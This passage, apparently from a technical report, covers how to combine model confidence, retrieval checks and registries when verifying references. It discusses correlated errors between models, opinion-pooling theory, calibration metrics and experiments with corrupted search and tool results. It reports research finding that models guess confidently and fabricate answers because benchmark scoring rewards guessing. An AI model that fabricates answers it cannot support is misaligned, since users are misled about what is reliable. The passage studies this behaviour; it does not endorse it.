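The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, though that doesn't make the method useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating what the experiment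 had involved.

Independence is also hard to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a million runs, a tester would need about three million runs without a joint failure. Reference checkers make far more mistakes, so an operator can count their joint errors in a labelled sample of ordinary size.

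### Shared errors among language models

Language models can easily produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this. A system can also send the same factual question to several models and take a vote, but the models may share mistakes too.

One way to measure whether two models make the same errors is to count how often they choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If there are three wrong options, two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this measure and finds that errors are correlated, substantially more so for accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. An operator who replaces a weak second model with a strong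 one therefore gains accuracy but may lose some independence. Some of the agreement may arise because good models are especially drawn to wrong options that are nearly right, but whatever the cause, shared errors still skew a vote toward the wrong answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the poor result to correlated errors, but weak models could also make the vote less accurate than the best model, as in the example with accuracies of 99%, 80% and 80%. Still, 15 independent models that were each right on only 70% of yes-or-no questions would have a correct majority 95% of the time, so weakness alone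 would explain the result only if many of the models were quite poor.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors range from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. If three forecasters have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters:

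3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

The paper takes its usual range for people, 0.1 to 0.3, from earlier research, so those people did not answer the same 568 questions. Forecasting errors also include the effects of events nobody could have foreseen, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction. Models' errors could be less correlated on settled facts, such as whether an article exists.

Retrieval checks have the same weakness when a model judges the documents. If that model comes from the same developer as the one that wrote the answer, it is more likely to make the same mistakes, so its agreement should count for less.

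### Deferring to two experts

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which a non-expert hears from several experts. Deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's probability as one's own. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, connects deference to calibration: a listener who knows nothing else relevant should believe a calibrated forecaster.

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes deferring to an expert who has more data from deferring to one who judges evidence better. Crossref is like the first kind of expert, because it holds records that the researcher has never seen. A model that is good at telling a journal's own page from a copied bibliography is like the second. The difference matters when the researcher has information the source lacks, such as that the journal never registers its articles. She should then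 largely ignore the empty Crossref search, but if she is relying on a model's better judgement, she should give it the new information and ask again.

A natural way to use two experts is to trust each one alone and average them when they differ. Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that this is impossible. He imagines two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, and a listener who wants to satisfy four conditions:

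1. The listener is not certain that the two forecasts will be the same.
2. If Al's forecast is a, and the listener knows nothing else, the listener's probability of rain is a.
3. If Bert's forecast is b, and the listener knows nothing else, the listener's probability of rain is b.
4. If the listener knows both forecasts, the probability is αa + βb, where the weights α and β are fixed, positive and add up to 1.

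No set of probabilities that obeys the usual rules can meet all four conditions. Schwarz explains why in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, using extreme forecasts. Suppose neither Al nor Bert ever gives a chance of rain below 10%. If Bert sometimes gives more than 10% when Al gives 10%, the average of their forecasts in those cases is sometimes above 10% and never below it. The probability of rain given Al's 10% must then be above 10%, which contradicts the second condition.

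Gallow's proof doesn't need a lowest forecast. If Al's forecast is a, the second and fourth conditions together require that a equals αa plus β times the expected value of Bert's forecast. Bert's expected forecast must therefore be a as well. By the same reasoning, if Bert's forecast is b, Al's expected forecast is b. It follows that the expected values of A², AB and B² are all equal, where A and B are the two forecasts, so

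E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

A squared difference can average zero only if the forecasts are certain to be the same, which the first condition rules out.

The same result applies to software. If a model's confidence and a retrieval score are both calibrated but sometimes differ, a fixed weighted average of them cannot always equal the probability that the answer is right given both signals.

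Gallow suggests two ways to resolve this, using an example in which two forecasters, Al and Bert, each give a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. The listener could average the forecasts but stop deferring to either forecaster alone. A listener who does this and learns only that Al's forecast is 1/3 would assign a probability of 5/12. Alternatively, the listener could use a fixed ranking and always follow Al when the two differ. This gives the right probability only if Bert's forecast adds no information to Al's.

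Schwarz replies that one can defer to both sources if the way of combining them varies from case to case. Suppose one source is today's objective chance of rain, 80%, and the other is what you will believe tomorrow. If you see rain tomorrow, tomorrow's belief should take precedence, but if you never look outside, the 80% should stand. A registry and a model can be treated similarly. A registry record that contradicts the model's reference should usually prevail, but an empty search should not if the registry has poor coverage.

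Varying the weights does not avoid the contradiction, however. In Gallow's example with 1/3 and 2/3, it arises even if averaging applies only when the forecasts agree. In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Wroński and Gyenis (2024) extend his result to every method that keeps the shared forecast when the forecasters agree and gives an answer strictly between their forecasts when they differ, provided each forecaster has finitely many possible forecasts.

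They also show that slightly imperfect trust can be enough. In one of their examples, the forecasters disagree 4% of the time, and the listener can follow one exactly and the other to within 0.2 percentage points. If the aim is good probabilities on average, the theorem matters little for sources that rarely disagree. But an arbitration policy is meant for the cases where sources do disagree, and an average over all cases can hide large errors in those cases.

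### Pooling opinions

An opinion pool is a rule for combining several probabilities. Linear pooling takes their weighted average. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes the weighted average of their log odds when the question is yes or no. It gives more influence to probabilities near 0% or 100% than linear pooling does. If one source reports exactly 0%, the logarithmic result is also 0% unless another source reports 100%.

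Both methods return 80% when two sources each report 80%, which can be wrong. If two detectives have different evidence and each is 80% sure that the same suspect is guilty, Schwarz notes, someone who hears from both may reasonably be more than 80% sure. When the evidence is independent given the truth, Bayes' rule gives

combined odds = odds from source 1 × odds from source 2 / prior odds

The division prevents the system from counting the prior twice, since both sources have already used it. The table compares the three methods with equal weights and a prior of 50%:

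| Reports | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% and 60% | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| 99% and 20% | 60% | 83% | 96% |

Forgetting to divide by the prior odds can change a decision. Suppose 80% of a model's references are real, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Two independent checks each give a reference a 90% probability of being real, or odds of 9 to 1, with the base rate already included. The combined odds are 9 × 9 / 4, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95.3%. With the costs from the previous section, the reference should go to review. Without the division, the probability is 98.8%, and the system would accept the reference.

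What to conclude when two sources agree depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, illustrates this with an urn that holds equal numbers of black and white marbles. Someone secretly marks one marble and puts it in a jar with nine others from the urn. An expert looks into the jar, sees that eight of the ten marbles are white, and gives an 80% chance that the marked marble is white. If a second expert looks into the same jar and also says 80%, the probability stays at 80%. If the second expert instead sees the marked marble with nine newly drawn ones and also says 80%, the probability rises to 94%.

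For cases in between, Weatherson suggests estimating a number k, which is 0 when the experts share all their evidence and 1 when their evidence is independent. The combined estimate is a weighted average, with weight 1 − k on the result of logarithmic pooling and weight k on the result for independent evidence. If both experts report 80% and k is 0.5, the estimate is 87%. This method comes close to the exact answers in his marble examples, but a system that retrieves two web pages would still need a way to estimate k, such as checking whether one page cites the other or repeats its typing errors.

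Roussos objects to the full Bayesian approach because it requires so many judgements, about each expert, each claim, every possible report and the connections between experts. A reference checker can simplify the task by treating each of its three signals as either positive or negative. That gives eight combinations, and an operator can count how often each appears among real and fabricated references. These counts reflect any dependence between the signals. But some combinations will be rare, so their rates will be uncertain even in a sample of several hundred references.

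*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of these methods, concludes that no single one works for every occasion. It also discusses keeping a range instead of a single number, so that reports of 20% and 40% become an interval from 20% to 40%. The system then needs a rule for acting on an interval, such as the worst-case rule in the previous section.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and Zadeh's example

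Dempster–Shafer theory is another way to represent what a source leaves open. For each source, a total weight of 1 is divided among sets of possibilities. Some of the weight can go on "real", some on "fabricated" and some on "either", for evidence that doesn't distinguish between them. This suits an empty database search, because most of the weight can go on "either" when the registry has poor coverage.

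Dempster's rule combines two sources that each assign weights to sets of possible answers. It multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other and assigns the product to the answers that the two sets share. It discards the products from sets that share no answers, then scales up the remaining products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a web page puts 0.8 on "real" and 0.2 on "either", while an empty registry search puts 0.6 on "fabricated" and 0.4 on "either". The products are:

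- real: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- fabricated: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- either: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- conflict: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining weights by 0.52, which gives 0.62 for "real", 0.23 for "fabricated" and 0.15 for "either". Under the theory, the support for "real" is therefore between 62% and 77%, depending on how much of the weight for "either" is included.

Lotfi Zadeh, who discussed the rule in *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* (1986), is known for a counterexample with two doctors. The first gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The second gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The rule eliminates meningitis and concussion because only one doctor considers each possible. It multiplies the two tumour probabilities to get 0.0001, then scales this up to 1, so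 the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors think it very unlikely.

The same thing could happen with an article's date. If a model gives 99% to 2019 and 1% to 2020, and a registry match gives 99% to 2021 and 1% to 2020, the rule makes 2020 certain.

Defenders answer that the problem is how Zadeh describes the evidence. *Zadeh Example*, which accompanies an R software package for Dempster–Shafer calculations, models the case as a small network and gets a realistic result from Dempster's own rule. The disjunctive rule of combination, which gives each product to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap, produces the same result. It puts 98% of the weight on "meningitis or concussion" and only 0.01% on a tumour alone. This leaves the doctors' disagreement unresolved, which is a good reason to order another test.

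A simpler change is to allow that each doctor may be wrong. If each doctor's report keeps 1% of its weight for "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives a tumour about 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion about 49% each. The original result depended on each doctor treating the other's main diagnosis as impossible. Replacing Dempster's rule with Bayes' rule would not fix this, because ordinary Bayesian multiplication produces the same error with the same zeros.

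In Zadeh's example, Dempster's rule discards 99.99% of the total weight as conflict, but the final result doesn't show this unless the software reports it separately. Whoever builds the system therefore needs to have it report the discarded share. The system could then withhold the answer or ask for review when that share is high. This would not catch copied errors, because two web pages with the same fake reference do not conflict. Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent, so if each page puts 0.8 on "real", the combined weight rises to 0.96.

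## Tests of how well confidence and retrieval checks predict correct answers

The likelihood ratios in the running example were invented. Researchers have measured how well real confidence scores and retrieval checks separate right answers from wrong ones, but the results depend heavily on the model, the questions and the measure used.

### Calibration error and discrimination

Suppose a model lists ten references and states a confidence for each:

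| Stated confidence | References | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 30 points |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each row's share of the references. Here it is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 18 percentage points, or 0.18. Small samples inflate the figure. The first row has only four references, which can't be right exactly 90% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a gap of at least 10 points there.

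Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC. Pairing each of the six real references with each of the four fabricated ones gives 24 pairs. Confidence is higher for the real reference in 11 pairs and tied in 8. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 15/24, or 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

An operator with a labelled sample can correct the model's calibration by replacing its stated confidence levels of 90%, 80% and 50% with the measured rates of 75%, 50% and 50%. On these ten references, that reduces the calibration error to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.63 because the new percentages don't make the model better at telling real references from fabricated ones.

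An arbitration policy needs calibration to compare a probability with a decision threshold, such as the 97.5% for accepting a reference in the running example. It needs discrimination to decide which references go to a reviewer who has time for only a few. Discrimination also limits how far the likelihood ratio for confidence can be from 1, so it matters more if the operator can measure the ratios. But AUROC is only a rough guide to when a system can accept an answer, because it averages over all pairs, while that decision depends only on the answers with the highest confidence. In the table, a quarter of the highest-confidence references are fabricated, so this model's confidence could not justify accepting any reference without other evidence.

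The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The confidence ratings for the ten references score 0.27. A model that gave every reference 60% would do better, at 0.24, even though its confidence would be useless for ranking the references.

A model can have low calibration error and still make things up often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

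### Which form of confidence works best

In tests on three open reasoning models, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated percentages with agreement among samples. The models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, answered questions from 17 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Measure | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
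|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated percentage | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Two samples with both agreement and stated percentages did better than eight samples with either measure alone. With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so many answers tie, and the stated percentages can break those ties. Del and colleagues tested only the ranking, so their result doesn't contradict Gallow's proof that a fixed average of two calibrated sources can't always be the right probability.

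The stated percentage predicted correct answers least well in law and history, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.64 from one sample. Even the combined measure with eight samples reached only 0.68 and 0.72. Giving a literature reference is probably more like answering questions in these subjects than like doing mathematics, because the model has to recall the reference and can't derive it.

Token-level methods are sometimes better than stated percentages and sometimes worse. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.55 for the stated percentage and 0.70 for a score based on how spread out the token probabilities were. A classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.81, but this requires access to the model's internals. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, found that neither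 method was consistently better calibrated. GPT-4o-mini had calibration errors below 0.20 for stated percentages and up to 0.49 for token probabilities, while on one benchmark MiniCPM-V-2.6 had errors of 0.37 for stated percentages and 0.26 for token probabilities.

Another token-level method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and measure the probability it gives to the word "True". With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.32 for this method and 0.38 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. Neither score would be usable as a probability without correction.

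Which confidence measure performs best can also depend on how the measures are scored. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples correlated most strongly with correctness, but withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence left fewer errors among the rest than withholding those with the lowest agreement. With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance. The paper concludes that no measure it tested was reliable enough to be the sole basis for withholding an answer.

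Large commercial models have much lower calibration errors on ordinary test questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though a human tester did better than any model. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, at 0.344 and 0.198 respectively.

Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of resolving a conjecture, but it resolved nine of them (10.3%). Its calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 it would have received by giving every conjecture a 10.3% chance. Open conjectures are far harder than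 looking up a reference, but the results show how overconfident a recent model can be when most of its attempts fail.

Most users see only the wording of an answer, not a confidence percentage. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer 142 factual questions and recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A hedge therefore divides the odds that an answer is right by 2.2, while the absence of one multiplies them by only 1.18. The AUROC for wording was 0.56.

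The models also hedged little when a question lacked essential information. Sadi and colleagues turned a question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, into "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of such questions and answered most of the others. The error rate among these answers was 52.0%, against 39.1% for the complete questions, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only slightly, from 22.3% to 27.3%. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so other settings might give better results.

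### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and his co-authors argue that common tests reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so if Kalai and his co-authors are right, models will learn to guess.

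SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues report these results for two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When told that only right answers earned credit and invited to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions were therefore not due to being less able to answer correctly.

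Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple arbitration policy on four larger models. Each model answered twice, and the system withheld the answer if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. The check also reduced both wrong and right answers for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models.

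Their remedy is to state the scoring in the prompt, using penalties like those in the decision theory section. The consistency check then improved the results at every penalty they tried, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of withholding. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. These penalties correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%, below the 95.2% that the running example needs when no reviewer is available. An operator therefore can't rely on a prompt alone to make a model withhold doubtful references.

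Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This penalty discourages guesses with less than a 50% chance of being right, but not a guess with a 60% chance, which would be far too risky in the running example.

The experiment shows what each scoring method rewards, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to benchmark scores when they train models. Kalai and colleagues also concede that the usual tests have an advantage, because real users rarely state how serious a mistake would be.

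Scoring is only part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, a model that has had only its initial training on text will have an error rate on arbitrary facts at least roughly equal to the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This fits the birthdays of obscure people better than it fits references, which authors and journals tend to repeat across the web, but models still fabricate references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which is a good reason to give a registry considerable weight.

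### Confidence after a search

A model that can search does not have to rely on memory, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. Reading search results may also make a model more confident in its mistakes.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three ways of running Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. It answered from memory, used a tool because the prompt told it to, or used the tool after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. The tool was a search engine for general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems from two years of the AIME competition and from MATH-500. Xuan and colleagues then took the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings and averaged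 its stated confidence on them. The table gives that average, with accuracy on the whole task in brackets:

| Task | Tool | Memory only | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% (15.5%) | 90.1% (34.3%) | 94.8% (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% (18.7%) | 91.1% (22.4%) | 96.7% (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% (12.2%) | 91.5% (4.4%) | 86.8% (18.2%) |
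| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% (15.7%) | 90.4% (5.8%) | 87.9% (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% (63.4%) | 91.3% (48.6%) | 89.0% (77.0%) |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers by 7 to 11 percentage points after training, and code lowered it by 8 to 10. Even with code, the model's average confidence in its wrong mathematics answers was at least 86.8%.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. An interpreter returns an error message when a program fails, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can seem to support the answer. The experiment doesn't isolate feedback as the cause, because it tested the interpreter only on mathematics and the search engine only on general knowledge.

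Search probably reduced the model's overall calibration error by making more answers right, even though it made the model more confident in the answers it still got wrong. From memory, the model answered 15.5% of Natural Questions items correctly. If its confidence was about 88% on all of them, its calibration error was about 0.72. The trained search agent's measured error was 0.528.

To improve calibration, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence q:

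- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A right answer earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. A simpler reward, which subtracts (1 − q)² from 1 for a right answer and q² from 0 for a wrong one, lacks this separation. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model reports 0% confidence, so it can avoid penalties by always reporting 0%, even if its answers are wrong. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the simpler reward cut calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the separated reward, calibration error was 0.303 and accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%.

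Xuan and colleagues trained three models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on SimpleQA Verified, a checked set of 1,000 questions that they had not used in training. The separated reward changed accuracy by less than two percentage points and had these effects:

| Model | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
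|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.610 | 0.192 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.441 | 0.150 | 0.776 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.287 | 0.106 | 0.874 | 0.929 |

The rise in AUROC matters because rescaling the old scores could not have produced it. The same reward also cut the calibration error of the agent that used code from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but its error on AIME 2025 was still 0.519 after training.

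These models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. Still, Sánchez (2026) reports in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that agents from six leading companies, when searching a folder of financial documents, stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

Confidence stated after a search is therefore not a second, independent signal. Suppose the system in the running example had asked for the model's confidence after the web search instead of before it. A page that lists a fabricated article looks much like a page that lists a real one, so the model would probably report high confidence in both cases. Once the system had accounted for the page, the likelihood ratio for high confidence would be close to 1 instead of 1.5, and the probability that the article exists would be 76% instead of 82%.

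An operator can avoid this by recording confidence before the search. Otherwise, the operator should measure how often high confidence follows a page match, separately for real and fabricated references.

### How accurate retrieval checks are

The last step of a retrieval check is to judge whether a document supports the answer. Researchers usually test an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model and two people each labelled 70 pairs of a clinical claim and a quotation as fully supported, partially supported or neither. The model agreed with one person on 91.4% of pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 91.4%. Both people accepted all 30 pairs that the model called fully supported, but with only 30 pairs, the true error rate for such verdicts could be almost 10%.

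*Verified Misguidance* (2026) used an older model, gpt-4o-mini, to classify citations in the output of search-based systems. The model's classifications agreed with the majority classification of three people with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

For multimodal search systems, *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models' judgements with those of two annotators. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims among 101. Gemini-3 Flash missed none of them and GPT-5.2 missed one, with three to five false alarms on the 55 supported claims. GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that the other annotator considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. When the two annotators labelled the same 49 claims, they agreed on 87.8%, so some of the apparent errors reflect differences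 in what people count as supported.

Agreement was lower when researchers assessed long reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and marked a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it. They agreed with the automatic judge on 69% of claims. In 85% of disagreements, or about a quarter of all claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported. Some claims were hard to interpret, and excluding the system that produced many of these raised agreement to 75%. This judge was too lenient, but GPT-5.2 was stricter than one of the annotators in the multimodal test, so an operator can't assume that a judge will err in a particular direction.

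In one condition of *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own. Their agreement with GPT-4o is weaker evidence that its labels are correct, because seeing them first may have influenced people's choices.

None of these agreement rates measures whether the documents are reliable, and in the running example it is the web page's reliability that is in question.

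A retrieval check can also fail earlier, by not finding the right document. Sánchez compared six agents on 41 synthetic finance and insurance questions. In one condition, the agents received only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, they received the whole folder. Each agent tried each question three times:

| Agent | Errors with the right documents only | Errors with the full folder |
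|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Fable 5 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 10.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8% | 32.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 17.1% | 26.0% |

On average, the error rate with only the right documents was 57% of the rate with the full folder. This suggests that more than half of the errors would remain even with a perfect search. Similarly, the errors inspected for *Peerify* included more mistakes in judging passages than in finding them.

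Sánchez warns that the comparison is not an exact division. With the full folder, an agent may find a document but misread it because of the surrounding noise. The scoring program may also reject a valid answer, and his audit found that several conclusions depended on how the program worked. Sánchez wrote the paper alone at a company, Toryx, and used documents created for the project.

The agents did much better when a question required fewer linked look-ups. With two look-ups, every agent answered every question correctly when given only the relevant documents, and at least 91.7% correctly when given the full folder. With five, accuracy ranged from 55% to 86% with the relevant documents and from 38% to 71% with the full folder. Checking whether one article exists should therefore be among the easier tasks, if the system searches a reliable source.

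### Why benchmark figures don't transfer

Calibration error can change sharply when only the share of correct answers changes. Xuan and colleagues also ran their search agents on SimpleQA Verified with a live web search service instead of the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Before calibration training, switching the 3-billion-parameter agent to live search raised its accuracy from 34.8% to 76.2% and lowered its calibration error from 0.610 to 0.213. In both cases, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 0.97, which suggests that the agent was about 97% confident throughout. It looked much better calibrated with live search mainly because it was right more often.

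Models' stated confidence remains miscalibrated even after calibration training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged a model's stated confidence over several samples that gave the same answer. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions like those in the training set, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. The error on unfamiliar questions after training was still slightly higher than the error on familiar questions before training.

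AUROC depends on the mix of questions, though not directly on the base rate. A benchmark that includes both famous and obscure papers gives a model many easy pairs to rank. A researcher who asks only about obscure papers would find the same model's confidence less useful.

The base rate matters for retrieval checks too, because researchers often test judges on samples with roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Consider a judge that misses 2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 7% of supported ones, close to GPT-5.2's error rates with the stricter annotator. About 7% of its flags would be false alarms if half of all claims were unsupported, but that share would rise to 58% if only 5% of claims were unsupported.

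## Experiments on what models do when their sources conflict

Many systems have no explicit rule for choosing between conflicting sources. They put retrieved documents into the prompt and let the model write the answer, so the outcome depends on what the model tends to do when a document contradicts what it learned in training. To measure that tendency, researchers ask a model a question without sources, then ask again with a source that supports a different answer. They count how often the model keeps its first answer and how often it switches to the source's. If they count only the questions that the model first answered correctly, the result shows how often an incorrect source leads the model to give up a correct answer.

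The experiments below draw more on *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) than on the work of Longpre and colleagues, who swapped names in passages in 2021. *ClashEval* has more than 1,200 questions on six subjects, including drug dosages and Olympic records, each with a document that contains the answer. Wu, Wu and Zou changed the answers in the documents by amounts ranging from subtle to absurd. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o, gave up a correct answer for the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the wrong answer was far from the truth or when they had given their original answer a high token probability.

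The models were therefore roughly weighing the document against their own confidence. A test with deliberately altered documents can't show whether they gave the document too much weight, because that depends on how often documents are wrong in real use.

### Corrupted tool results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, applied the same idea to agents, which are models that decide for themselves when to call a tool. They gave 14 models three tasks and altered what the tools returned:

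- For 418 factual questions, the agent searched the web, and a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in the search results.
- For summaries of papers and novels, the agent called a second model (a sub-agent), and a false claim replaced one of the main claims in the sub-agent's report.
- For 300 arithmetic problems, the agent ran code, and every number in the output was wrong by a factor of up to 2, with the sign reversed in half of the problems.

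The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

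As in ClashEval, agents adopted strange answers less often than plausible ones. For example, a plausible wrong answer to "Who is the German chancellor?" was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Replacing such answers with invented names or implausible numbers reduced adoption to 36.9%, and replacing them with the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", reduced it to 12.6%. In the arithmetic task, agents were also more likely to adopt a wrong number if it had the right sign.

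Following the search can be a good policy even for a model with a high adoption rate. The six models that Yang and colleagues tested further answered about 53% of the factual questions correctly from memory and 94.2% with unaltered search results. Even if they got every question wrong when the results were corrupted, searching would give more right answers than memory as long as the results were right on more than 56% of questions. Some of the questions also have answers that change from month to month, so a model has good reason to distrust its memory of them.

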